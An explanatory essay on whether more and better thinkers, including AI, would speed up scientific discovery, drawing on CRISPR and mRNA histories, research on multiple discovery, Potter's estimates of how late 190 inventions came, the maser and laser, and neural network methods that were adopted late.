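Ideas and notice account for 14 of these 36 years, or about 40%. The years from 1993 to 2005 are the hardest to divide, because a lack of support and a lack of knowledge made each other worse. Attributing nearly all of those years to neglect, and more of the years after 2005, would raise the total to about 20. Amodei's claim therefore fits mRNA better than CRISPR.

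Most of the neglect also differed from Mendel's. Merck and Transgène knew the work well but judged it a bad investment. Better thinkers could have shortened this wait only by changing such judgements or making the next experiments much cheaper. Stronger support did not guarantee success, either. Eli Gilboa's mRNA cancer treatment won backing early and reached human trials by the late 1990s, but a late version failed in a large trial.

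### Would better thinkers have built the tools sooner?

If no time had been spent waiting for an idea or for people to notice existing work, CRISPR editing would have arrived 1.3 times as fast, counting from 1987, and mRNA vaccines 1.6 times as fast, counting from 1984. The more generous divisions, which count more of the time as waiting, raise these figures to about 1.6 and 2.3. The speed-up for CRISPR editing would have been 1.7 if counted instead from Mojica's match in 2003, when the function of CRISPR first became clear.

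However, Amodei's prediction concerns the number of discoveries per year, which could rise tenfold even if each discovery took as long as before. Ten times as many teams could each spend 25 years on a different problem. This works less well when all the teams need the same thing and it isn't available yet. In 1990, ten groups studying ten unexplained stretches of bacterial DNA would have searched the same nearly empty databases.

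Amodei's best reply is that better thinkers would have filled the sequence databases sooner. Genome sequencing is on his own list of major discoveries, so he can treat the wait for sequences as another wait for ideas. The CRISPR record gives him some support. Ishino's team needed several months to read the repeats in 1987, partly because the DNA folded on itself and stopped their enzyme, which worked at 37°C. A modern laboratory can read the same region in a day, using a reaction that runs at 72°C. Much of that improvement came from clever chemistry. The lipid nanoparticles also depended on the idea that a fat could be charged during manufacture and neutral in the body.

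McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei, gives reasons to doubt that tools would improve as fast as thinking. Copying a gene and putting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, can take a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Testing even a protein designed on a computer requires DNA that can cost hundreds of dollars. One London laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining its experiment, a fault it could not have found by reading.

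But some of McCarty's own remedies are ideas, such as replacing *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides in under 10. That would roughly halve one common delay. Costs can fall by much more than half. Sequencing a human genome cost $100 million in 2001 and $700 in 2021. The price of making DNA fell about 200-fold over a similar period but has not fallen since 2020.

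The strength of the reply also depends on whether anyone could have known which tool to build. Researchers working on mRNA in the 1990s knew they needed a better carrier, so more thinking could have gone directly to that problem. Nobody studying CRISPR in 1990 knew that viral sequences would explain the repeats. More thinking would have helped there mainly by speeding up sequencing in general, which biologists wanted for many other reasons.

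If better thinking had cut the waits for ideas and notice to a tenth and halved the wait for the means, CRISPR editing would have arrived about 2.5 times as fast and mRNA vaccines about 2.9 times as fast. If the wait for the means had instead fallen to a quarter, both would have arrived roughly five times as fast. For CRISPR editing to arrive ten times as fast, better thinkers would have had to fit more than 19 years of sequencing and experiments into about two years. Zhang's work on human cells alone took nearly two years.

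## How often two groups make the same discovery

Between 2003 and 2005, three groups in Spain and France independently worked out that the spacers in CRISPR came from viruses. If any one of them had given up, the others would still have made the discovery at about the same time. If most discoveries are like this, enough people are already thinking about each question, and more thinking would mostly produce duplicate discoveries. If few are, an idea that one person misses may go undiscovered for decades.

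### What the lists left out

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. It includes calculus, oxygen, the telephone, and Mendel's results, which were rediscovered in 1900. Ogburn reprinted the list in *Inventions, Mental Ability and Culture*, a chapter of his book *Social Change* (1922). He argued there that inventors need ability, but can achieve little without the earlier inventions that a new one combines. Once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to put them together. He thought it truer to call "the existing culture" rather than necessity the mother of inventions.

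Ogburn considered some inventions probably inevitable, but he could not explain why people seem to have invented the wheel only once, even though many societies had rolling logs and domesticated animals.

Another sociologist, Robert Merton, collected 264 cases in 1961 and made the stronger claim that multiple discovery is the rule and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. In John Hedley Brooke's summary of the argument, others would usually have made the same discovery too, but they stopped when they heard the news. Merton (1963) writes in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

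Nobody can calculate a rate from such lists, because their compilers searched for duplicates and did not count the discoveries that people made only once. The 148 cases could be most of the important discoveries or a tiny share of them. Some entries also provide little evidence about speed. For example, Ogburn and Thomas credit the principle of hydrostatics to Archimedes and to Simon Stevin, who published more than 1,800 years later.

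### Multiples by luck

Simultaneous discoveries would occur even if no discovery were inevitable. The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested a model in which people make many independent attempts and succeed at random. If each possible discovery gets $\mu$ successes on average, the probability that exactly $k$ people make it follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\,\mu^{k}}{k!}$$

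In an example with 1,000 possible discoveries and an average of one success each, 368 are never made, 368 are made by one person each, 184 by two people, and 80 by three or more. A historian would find only the 632 that were made, because the 368 failures would leave no trace. Of those 632, 264 (42%) would be multiples, and the historian might well conclude that discovery is inevitable.

The psychologist Dean Simonton found in 1978 that this distribution predicts almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail completely. In 1979 he compared three explanations, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance fit the data best, followed by the spirit of the times and then individual genius. Simonton summarises his papers in *Abstracts 1-199*.

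More recent data fit Price's simple version less well. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined four collections, including Merton's and a larger one of Simonton's. In all of them, more discoveries had many independent discoverers than the Poisson distribution predicts. Disputed credit may account for some of the excess. Ogburn and Thomas's list has six entries that name six or more people, while a fitted Poisson curve would give about two such entries. But the list marks five of the six as mere claims, including the telescope, which nine people claimed.

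We would also expect this excess if some questions attract far more searchers than others. That would increase the number of discoveries that nobody makes. Suppose half of the 1,000 possible discoveries are made 1.9 times on average and the other half 0.1 times. The overall average is still one, but the share that nobody makes rises from 37% to 53%.

Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. They built their own collection from influential papers that displaced the same predecessor, meaning that later authors cited the new paper instead of the old one. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, both reformulated Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same discovery. The method can also miss papers that do contain the same discovery. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust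 measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that a single citation from one such paper to the other can move the underlying score from its maximum to its minimum.

### Rates from surveys, proteins and patents

Measuring how often two groups make the same discovery requires counting the duplicates among all the work in a field. Clancy collected several attempts to do this.

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966. Of these, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%.

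Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data, from structural biology. Researchers who work out a protein's three-dimensional shape deposit it in a shared databank, usually in confidence until they publish. The deposits show when two teams had been working on the same protein without knowing it. Hill and Stein found that this happened for 2.9% of proteins from 1999 to 2017, counting very closely related proteins as the same. Almost every structure in the field goes into the databank, so this is close to a census.

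Painter and colleagues looked for technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011. Of 3,488 terms that reappeared in a later year, 197 (5.6%) had entered the field in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers came from the same authors, and Clancy thinks the true figure is probably also around 2 to 3%.

Other methods give far lower rates. Michaël Bikard identified likely twins among biomedical papers by looking for pairs that later authors repeatedly cite inside the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million papers, or about 0.04%. The method undercounts because it only works for papers that have at least five citations and enough citing papers available in full.

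Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, so the patent office had to rule when two applicants claimed the same invention. It issued 1,329 such rulings between 1998 and 2014. Even if all of them involved independent inventions, they would equal only about 0.02% of the patents from those years. Clancy estimates from rejected applications that up to 8% of patents are reinvented within a decade, or about 0.8% a year. He puts little weight on this estimate because many inventors search for existing patents and drop ideas that somebody has already had.

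A rate of 2 to 3% is far below the 42% in the example of Price's model. If 2.5% of the discoveries made in some period were multiples, the model implies an average of 0.05 successes per possible discovery, so about 95% of possible discoveries would not have been made in that period. The calculation assumes that all discoveries are equally likely, which they are not.

### Major inventions are different

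In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), the engineer and writer Brian Potter checked about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, drawn from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, for independent parallel work. He found it for 105 of them (55%). For 72 (38%), more than one inventor succeeded or came close. For example, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

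The larger figure includes cases where somebody only described a plausible mechanism or tried and failed. For example, Julius Lilienfeld patented a kind of transistor in 1926 but almost certainly could not have built one with the materials of the time. In 33 of the 105 cases, somebody else had the idea or was working on it but did not get close to a working invention. In some of these, one more person having the same idea would have made little difference.

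Potter left out plainly derivative work, such as Thomas Hancock's process for hardening rubber, which Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. In many other cases, the records are too sparse to show whether inventors worked independently, and Potter usually trusted historians who said they did.

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley writes that almost all significant new technologies were invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. He adds that the exceptions often began with an accident or an error in an experiment. Potter's count supports a weaker claim, since he found no parallel work for 85 of the inventions he examined, though some parallel work may have gone unrecorded.

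Potter found no clear change in the rate between 1800 and 1970 and little difference between types of invention, such as chemical and mechanical. He thinks many of the ideas were fairly obvious. Once people understood electricity, many thought of using it to send signals, produce light or drive machines. If several people have an idea soon after it becomes possible, most of the earlier delay came from lacking the means rather than the idea, as with the spacers in CRISPR.

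However, Potter's percentages are not yearly rates, because duplicate inventions can come decades apart. Francisco Salvá proposed an electric telegraph in 1804, and Samuel Morse began work on his in 1832, apparently without knowing of such earlier efforts. If inventors had 20 years to duplicate one another's work, a yearly chance of about 2.4% would produce duplicates 38% of the time. With five years, the yearly chance would have to be about 9%.

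Importance probably explains much of the gap between Potter's figures and the rates for ordinary papers. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists knew before they started work. More groups worked on the proteins with higher predicted citation counts. The most popular cluster of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster.

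### How long a replacement would take

Clancy uses these rates to estimate whether somebody else would make a discovery if a scientist dropped the idea. If a project takes a year and the chance of being beaten to it is 2 to 3%, he assumes that somebody else has the same chance of making the discovery in each later year. The chance that nobody makes it in 20 years is then $0.97^{20}$ to $0.98^{20}$, or 54 to 67%. If the project takes two years, the yearly risk is half as large and the range is 74 to 82%. Both ranges are far above the 12% chance that an important idea, with a 10% yearly chance of discovery, goes undiscovered for 20 years.

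The average wait is one divided by the yearly chance of discovery. The table shows how the wait would change with ten times the effort under three assumptions. In the first, the yearly chance also rises tenfold. In the second, ten equally able groups search independently and sometimes succeed in the same year. In the third, the ten groups think so much alike that they are equivalent to only three independent groups.

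| Yearly chance now | Average wait now | Chance rises tenfold | Ten independent groups | Ten groups worth three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 5 years | 5.5 years | 17 years |
| 3% | 33 years | 3.3 years | 3.8 years | 11.5 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 1 year | 1.5 years | 3.7 years |

Duplication reduces the benefit of adding groups most when the chance of discovery is already high. For the 10% idea, even ten fully independent groups shorten the wait by a factor of less than seven.

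Clancy acknowledges that a constant yearly chance of discovery is a strong assumption. The chance may rise as related knowledge accumulates, or fall as scientists move on to other subjects. The rates also come from ideas that somebody was already working on, so the chance is probably lower for an idea that nobody has considered.

### Where the extra effort goes

Suppose a field has 10 promising ideas, each with a 10% chance of yielding a discovery in a given year, and 90 unpromising ones, each with a 2% chance. It would make 2.8 discoveries a year on average. With ten times the effort in the same proportions, and duplication only by chance, it would make about 23 in the first year, roughly eight times as many. If all the extra effort went to the promising ideas, it would make about 11. That would use up nearly all the promising ideas, so in the second year the field would make only two or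 three discoveries, no more than before the extra effort.

Researchers tend to work on the same problems, as the protein data show, and AI companies may too. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, lists Cook's theorem, a foundation of theoretical computer science, among many simultaneous discoveries. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in the same field, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic published a refutation by its own AI in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

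Crowding can also lower the quality of research. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein found that researchers finished the protein structures with the best prospects faster but less accurately. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests competition was part of the cause. Some of the time saved by racing may therefore be lost later, when somebody has to redo the structure.

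Merton gives two reasons not to dismiss duplicated effort as waste. First, nobody knows in advance which team will solve a hard problem. If each team has a 20% chance, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent teams will succeed, although an eleventh would add only two percentage points. Second, a result may be noticed sooner when several people publish it, because other scientists are less likely to overlook it. While journals kept rejecting Francisco Mojica's paper on CRISPR, two other groups were trying to publish the same finding.

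### Ideas that look unimportant at first

Clancy concludes that the main lines of science are fairly secure, and that the fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only later. If a scientist working on one of these gives up, it may be a long time before anyone tries again.

Potter doubts this is much of a risk. His list includes inventions that people wanted at the time, such as the miner's safety lamp, and discoveries whose importance became clear later, such as electrical induction. The overall rate of parallel work is high even with both kinds included. He calls this weak evidence because he did not calculate the rate for each kind separately.

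The overall rate could hide a large difference between inventions that people recognised as important in advance and those they didn't. If people had recognised 150 of the 190 inventions in advance, and 65% of those had parallel efforts, then only seven or eight of the other 40 (about 19%) would need parallel efforts to reach Potter's total of 105. That would support Clancy. The list also can't include an important idea that everybody has missed so far.

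### When scientists could not read each other's work

Scientists normally stop working on a problem when they hear that someone has solved it, so it is hard to observe how often they would have solved it themselves. War and political hostility have sometimes kept the news from reaching them.

The First World War split science into two camps. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. They also compared the titles of papers from each camp. Before 1914, a paper's closest matches in the other camp were about as similar to it as those in its own. The two camps' titles became less similar in every year of the war and did not fully converge afterwards.

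This counts against the view that the state of knowledge determines what scientists find next. It is weaker evidence that either side missed discoveries it would otherwise have made, because titles show what people worked on rather than what they found, and the war gave each country its own urgent problems.

Soviet and American mathematics stayed separate for much longer. Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up fields in Moscow that had far fewer researchers in the United States. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, although he had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet mathematician, whose colleagues had worked extensively on such problems.

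If the two countries had been completely cut off from each other for 40 years, and each discovery in one had a 2 to 3% chance per year of being made in the other, 30 to 45% of one side's discoveries would have remained unknown to the other. With a 10% yearly chance, fewer than 2% would have remained unknown. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians cited Soviet work much more after the Soviet Union collapsed, but the total number of papers and the citations to them changed little. Perhaps the most important results had already crossed the border, or Americans had found them independently. To help decide between these explanations, Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and counting how many had a Western equivalent.

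### Inevitable under which conditions?

Even a high rate of multiples would not prove that discoveries are inevitable. When two people make the same discovery, they often depend on the same earlier one. Church and Turing both started from Gödel's theorems, so their agreement shows that their result was likely once he had published them, but not that anybody else would have proved them.

Merton's view of single discoveries is also hard to test. If he can count every discovery made only once as a forestalled multiple, no number of single discoveries could prove him wrong. Ogburn similarly argued that a list of inventions made only once would mean little, since nobody needs to reinvent something well known. That is a fair point about any one invention, but the general claim can't be tested without independent evidence that others were close to the same discovery.

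Whether two discoveries count as the same depends on how broadly they are described. Ogburn and Thomas credit both Immanuel Kant and Pierre-Simon Laplace with the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, but note that Laplace's account was scientifically more detailed. Charles Parsons and Gustaf de Laval invented different types of steam turbine in the 1880s. Asking whether someone else would have invented a steam turbine therefore leads to a different answer than asking whether someone else would have invented Parsons's turbine.

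Merton accepted that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. Merton warned that if funders reduced the number of researchers on a problem far enough, its solution might stop being inevitable, at least for a time.

He also thought that progress does not depend on a few geniuses, because other scientists would eventually have made the same discoveries, though it would have taken many of them to match one genius. His evidence was that many undisputed geniuses had made discoveries that others also made independently. If he was right, many less gifted researchers, human or artificial, could do the work of a genius, provided they worked on the same questions.

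## How long 190 inventions waited after they became possible

Counts of multiple discovery show whether other people were close to an invention when it appeared, but not how long it had been possible. Several people could invent the same thing in the same decade and all be a century late. Brian Potter, who had counted the multiples in 2025, tried to estimate these delays in a May 2026 study.

The study covers 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970. For each one, Potter asked the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 to judge how much earlier than the real inventor a skilled, well-equipped team could have succeeded if given five years to build it. The team could use the knowledge and tools of its time but no new scientific framework.

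### Two dates for each invention

Potter asked for two dates because "possible" can mean barely possible or fairly easy. The earliest plausible date is when the team might first have managed the invention, and the straightforward date is when they could have done it without much difficulty. The gap is the number of years between one of these dates and the actual invention. Potter posted the full prompt and Claude's output for each invention online, as Marginal Revolution notes, so anyone can check the reasoning behind a date.

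For 166 of the inventions, Claude estimated when each could first plausibly have been made and when making it would have become straightforward. The actual invention came within 50 years of the first date in 64% of cases and within 50 years of the second in 90%. More than half were invented within ten years of the second date. Thirty inventions had gaps of more than 100 years. These gaps must be measured from the first date, since only about 17 inventions came more than 50 years after the second.

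Alex Tabarrok finds it reassuring that most useful technologies arrive soon after they become possible. That is a fair reading of the straightforward dates, but by the earliest plausible dates, more than a third of the inventions could have come over 50 years sooner. His list of those furthest behind their time includes five that needed neither electricity nor an engine. They are the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, followed by canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically.

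Missing technology held inventions back more often than missing science did. Jason Crawford's model of invention in The Roots of Progress includes examples of both. The light bulb had to wait for the science of electromagnetism, skyscrapers had to wait for cheap steel girders, and the threshing machine probably needed precision machining.

### The Wright Flyer

*Technology as a Search Problem* (Potter, 2026) notes that would-be inventors in the 19th century already knew roughly what a flying machine needed: surfaces to lift it, something to drive it and a means of control. Birds had shown that flight was possible. But engines were not light enough until about 1880, so powered flight became feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about 15 years later.

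More thinking could have saved some of those 15 years. Other inventors spent much effort on machines that didn't work, and Potter attributes much of the Wrights' success to their skill at gathering information, which let them settle on a working design much faster. Before 1880, however, extra thinkers would have had to work on engines, because better wing designs would not have been enough.

### The maser

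The maser, which produces or amplifies microwaves of a very pure frequency, seems to have been delayed mainly by the lack of an idea. It was the forerunner of the laser, which does the same with light. Both depend on stimulated emission, which Albert Einstein predicted in 1916. When a molecule has extra energy, radiation of the right wavelength can make it release that energy as more radiation of the same wavelength.

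Normally this effect is too weak to notice, because most molecules are in their lowest energy state and absorb radiation instead. Amplification requires more molecules in the higher state than in the lower one, a condition called population inversion. Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, calculated that even then the amplification would be slight.

In April 1951 Townes was in Washington for a meeting on how to generate shorter microwaves, which the US Navy wanted. According to Invention & Technology's *Amazing Light*, he was sitting on a park bench that morning when he thought of putting the molecules in a cavity of exactly the right size. The cavity would reflect the microwaves back and forth, and on each pass they would stimulate more emission. Townes had worked on radar during the war and knew from electronics how feedback can strengthen a signal.

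| Ingredient or step | Date |
|---|---|
| Theory of stimulated emission | 1916–17 |
| Devices that generate waves of about a centimetre | About 1940 |
| Cheap war-surplus radar parts | After 1945 |
| Population inversion demonstrated in a crystal | 1950 |
| Townes's idea of using a cavity | April 1951 |
| Working maser | April 1954 |

Townes himself thought the invention was late, and in *Ideas and stumbling blocks in quantum electronics* (1984) he suggested that this was probably because quantum physicists and electrical engineers did not know enough about each other's fields. On that view, most of the 34 years between Einstein's theory and the park bench passed because nobody had yet thought of the idea.

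The wait seems shorter if we count from when the equipment became available. Townes first planned to use waves of half a millimetre, but his group calculated that a cavity small enough for them would lose energy too quickly. They switched to 1.25 centimetres, a wavelength for which they could buy good detectors and other parts because of wartime radar. A team in 1930 would have had to develop much of this equipment first. Counting from about 1940, the idea took 11 years, nearly half of them during the war.

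The 1950 demonstration of population inversion was probably less essential. It encouraged Townes, but his maser used a different method. He sent a beam of ammonia through an uneven electric field, which pushed the low-energy molecules aside and let the high-energy ones continue.

The laser may be a better example of a missing idea. The American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea* says that scientists already had the theory and optical techniques to build one in the 1930s, but that nothing brought the two together. Townes and his brother-in-law Arthur Schawlow worked out a design in 1957 and 1958, with mirrors at the ends of a long tube. Optical researchers had used a similar arrangement for generations. Five kinds of laser were working by the end of 1960, two years after Schawlow and Townes published (Bromberg 1988, *The Birth of the Laser*). Theodore Maiman built the first using a ruby left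 over from maser experiments.

That speed shows that the parts were available in 1958, but not that they were available in 1930. At Columbia, potassium vapour darkened the glass tubes and attacked the seals. At Bell Laboratories, a team got its helium-neon laser to work only after earlier mirror assemblies had failed. The assembly that worked used mirrors made of several thin layers. A team in the 1930s would have faced the same problems with older equipment.

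By the early 1950s, the invention of the maser no longer depended on one person. Joseph Weber, a former Navy engineer, realised while taking a course in quantum mechanics that stimulated emission could amplify microwaves. He didn't think of using a cavity, and he dropped the idea after calculating that the effect would be tiny. In Moscow, Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov built a maser in 1955, a year after Townes. So the yearly chance of discovering it must have risen steeply after the war. Extra thinkers could have saved years if they had started in 1940, but perhaps only one year if they had started in 1951.

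### What the gaps imply for more thinking

Potter's imagined team has plenty of skill, money and time to think, but only the tools of its day. A field would be in much the same position if AI supplied extra thinking but left its laboratories and factories unchanged. The gap between when an invention became possible and when it was made is therefore a rough estimate of the years that extra thinking alone could have saved.

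Saving ten years per invention can add up when inventions depend on one another. In a hypothetical chain of five inventions, each becomes possible when the previous one exists, takes five years to build, and arrives ten years later than it could have. The whole chain takes 75 years, but it would take 25 without the delays, making progress three times as fast. With 50-year delays, the chain would take 275 years, and removing them would make progress 11 times as fast.

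The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the straightforward or the earliest plausible dates are more accurate. It also assumes that each invention depended only on the one before it. If an invention also needed a better metal from another industry, removing delays within the chain would save less time.

### Why the gaps may be too long

The imagined team has a large advantage over real inventors because it knows what to build. Potter describes invention as a search through possible arrangements of parts, materials and physical effects. In an illustration he borrows from Matt Clancy, an invention that could use or ignore each of 272 known regularities of nature would have $2^{272}$ possible combinations, more than some estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each bit of information halves the number of remaining candidates, so picking one target from a million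 takes about 20 bits. An instruction to build a stethoscope supplies all of them at once.

This matters most when the idea was the hard part. Telling a team in 1750 to make a tube for listening to the chest would have solved most of the problem, whereas a team in 1850 would already have had the idea of building an aeroplane. The stethoscope's gap therefore exaggerates how much time undirected thinking could have saved by much more than the aeroplane's gap does.

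Claude also knows how each invention turned out, so hindsight may mislead it as it misled Gregory Mandel's mock jurors. It can overlook a necessary part, as Crawford did with the early bicycle. It could also assume that every part the real inventor used was necessary, which would make its estimate of the gap too short.

The date an invention became possible also depends on what counts as "working". According to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, several inventors before Thomas Edison made incandescent bulbs that often worked but were impractical. If the first bulb that glowed counts as a success, the light bulb was possible much earlier than if it had to light a house at a reasonable price. Townes's first maser proved the principle with an output of about a hundredth of a microwatt, but the Navy had wanted a useful source of much shorter waves.

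Real inventors also need customers, whereas Potter's team is funded for its five years. In Crawford's model, an invention will not happen without a market, however feasible it is. Some long gaps may therefore exist because nobody would have bought the invention sooner, and better thinking would not have closed those gaps.

### Why they may be too short

The ban on new science has the opposite effect. Einstein's prediction of stimulated emission was a product of thought, yet Potter's team isn't allowed to make it. The maser's gap therefore can't be much more than 37 years, because the theory dates from 1916 and 1917. Better thinkers might have reached the theory sooner, although Einstein was building on quantum physics that was only a few years old. The five-year limit also rules out long programmes to develop better tools, and such programmes are how more thinking would have helped aviation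 before 1880.

Potter's list, like any record of discoveries, also omits inventions that nobody has made yet. In *The first laser*, Townes asked why nobody had invented lasers by about 1930, and then asked, "What other important phenomena are we blindly missing today?" An invention that has been possible since 1850 but still hasn't been made has already waited more than 170 years.

Nobody has measured these errors, so we can't say whether they cancel out. The straightforward dates are probably more reliable than the earliest plausible ones, because a team that finds the job fairly easy depends less on a lucky choice or a generous definition of success. That favours the smaller estimates of how much time more thinking could have saved on inventions that people eventually made, but it tells us little about inventions that nobody has made yet.

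### Why the very long gaps mostly ended by 1900

Of the 30 inventions with gaps of more than 100 years, 29 appeared before 1900. If these inventions had been spread evenly over the period, about 12 would have appeared in 1900 or later.

The gap would have narrowed somewhat even if people had not become better at inventing. Later inventions often relied on recent science and components, so they had not been possible for very long. The maser, for example, could not have been built before 1917, so it was at most 37 years late in 1954. Nineteenth-century inventors may also have made many of the inventions that had long been possible, such as the stethoscope, leaving fewer for later inventors. If this explains most of the narrowing, AI's effect on invention will depend mainly on how quickly it helps to produce new tools.

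The gaps may also have shrunk because there were more researchers. The United States had about 3,000 industrial laboratories in 1950 and more than 5,400 in 1960, according to Bromberg. Townes recalled in an interview that able physicists he knew in the 1930s taught in high schools and junior colleges or worked in the oil fields, because universities had no jobs for them. If more researchers shortened the gaps, AI systems that do research should shorten them further. But an invention that already arrives within ten years of becoming straightforward can come at most ten years sooner.

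Potter's 2025 count of multiples is evidence against this explanation. More researchers working on the same problems should have produced more multiples, but the count shows no clear rise over time. The share of inventions with several successes or near-successes may even have fallen in the 20th century. Faster news could have hidden a rise, though, because rivals would have heard of a success and stopped sooner.

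Better communication could also have shortened the gaps directly. At a conference in September 1959, Maiman learned that the groups trying to build gas lasers were struggling, and he returned to his laboratory to concentrate on ruby. After the same meeting, two IBM researchers dropped their other work to build a laser. If poor communication was the main obstacle, AI could help a great deal, because one model can draw on the literature of both quantum physics and electrical engineering. But knowledge of both fields may not be enough, since Weber knew radar and quantum mechanics and still did not think of the cavity.

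Stronger demand fits the history of the maser and laser at least as well. The American Institute of Physics' *Masers and Lasers, 1951-1960* traces the maser to efforts to push radar technology to shorter wavelengths. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, military money became plentiful. One company asked a US defence research agency for $300,000 to work on lasers and received $999,000.

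If demand closed the gaps, AI would mainly speed up inventions that somebody is willing to pay for. It could still increase the number of these by making speculative work cheaper. The Navy wanted millimetre waves and paid physicists to spend more than a year on a problem that existing devices could not solve. Townes invented the maser while looking for a way round that problem, although the Navy had never asked for one and the early masers did not produce the waves it wanted.

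## Neural network methods that were taken up late

Potter's list of inventions stops in 1970. The closest precedent for AI systems improving AI is the history of AI, in which several central methods came into wide use decades after they were first described. Unlike most sleeping beauties, some of the papers describing these methods had many readers during that time.

A neural network passes its input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds the products and passes on the result. To train a network, researchers run many examples through it and keep adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors.

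### Five methods and their dates

Backpropagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error, starting at the output and going back one layer at a time. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across an image, so it needs far fewer parameters than a network with separate detectors for every position. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks process a sequence item by item, with adjustable gates that control what stays in memory. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each piece of text, so it can have many more parameters for the same amount of calculation. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images and then make new images from pure noise.

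The dates below are the conventional ones, and researchers dispute some of them. The last column is a judgement.

| Method | First statement | First working demonstration | Wide use | Main wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970; for neural networks, 1974 | Mid-1980s | Late 1980s | Idea and notice |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 1989 | After 2012 | Computing power and data |
| LSTM | 1997 | 1997, on artificial tasks | About 2013–16 | Computing power and data |
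| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 1991 small, 2017 large | 2020s | Scale, and tricks for using it |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020, for high-quality images | 2022 | Probably a missing trick |

Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method behind backpropagation in 1970 without applying it to neural networks, and Paul Werbos proposed that use in 1974. Its use in neural networks was also a multiple discovery. In the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall the excitement of the 1980s, when several groups discovered that backpropagation could train networks with many layers of detectors.

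Computing power probably did not delay backpropagation. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group used it to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from zip codes. Figures from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who rebuilt that network in 2022, imply that the whole training took about 60 billion arithmetic operations. The fastest computer of 1964 could do about three million a second, enough to finish in about six hours. Few people had access to such a machine, and nobody had thousands of digitised, labelled digits to train on, but a smaller demonstration would have needed less computing and less data. Researchers lacked the method, and many also lacked a reason to look for it. Smooth units solved a problem with the on-or-off units in the best-known early networks, whose output did not show how a small change to a parameter would affect the error.

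The LSTM supplied a missing technique, because in earlier recurrent networks the error signal faded over long sequences. After 1997, its wider use depended mostly on more data and faster machines. Neural approaches to translation also existed by 1997, but statistical systems stayed ahead until other neural network techniques had matured in about 2014, according to Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) in *Position*.

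In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trace the idea of mixture-of-experts models to 1991. They attribute its success in large language models to later work that spread the experts over many chips, and they estimate that one such model trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary one. That benefit was not available in 1991, when nobody had a model large enough to need it.

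Diffusion is a better candidate for a method delayed by a shortage of insight. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the 2020 image models reused the U-Net, which other researchers designed in 2015 to outline structures in biomedical images. Diffusion and the U-Net therefore both existed in 2015, but it took five more years for the combination to work well. The 2020 models also had a simpler training objective, and chips had improved, so the missing combination may not explain the whole delay.

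### Image recognition in 2011 and 2012

Convolutional networks are the best-documented case of late adoption. For two decades after LeCun's 1989 results, mainstream computer vision relied on hand-designed features, as Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* recounts. Researchers trained only the final step, which sorted images by those features.

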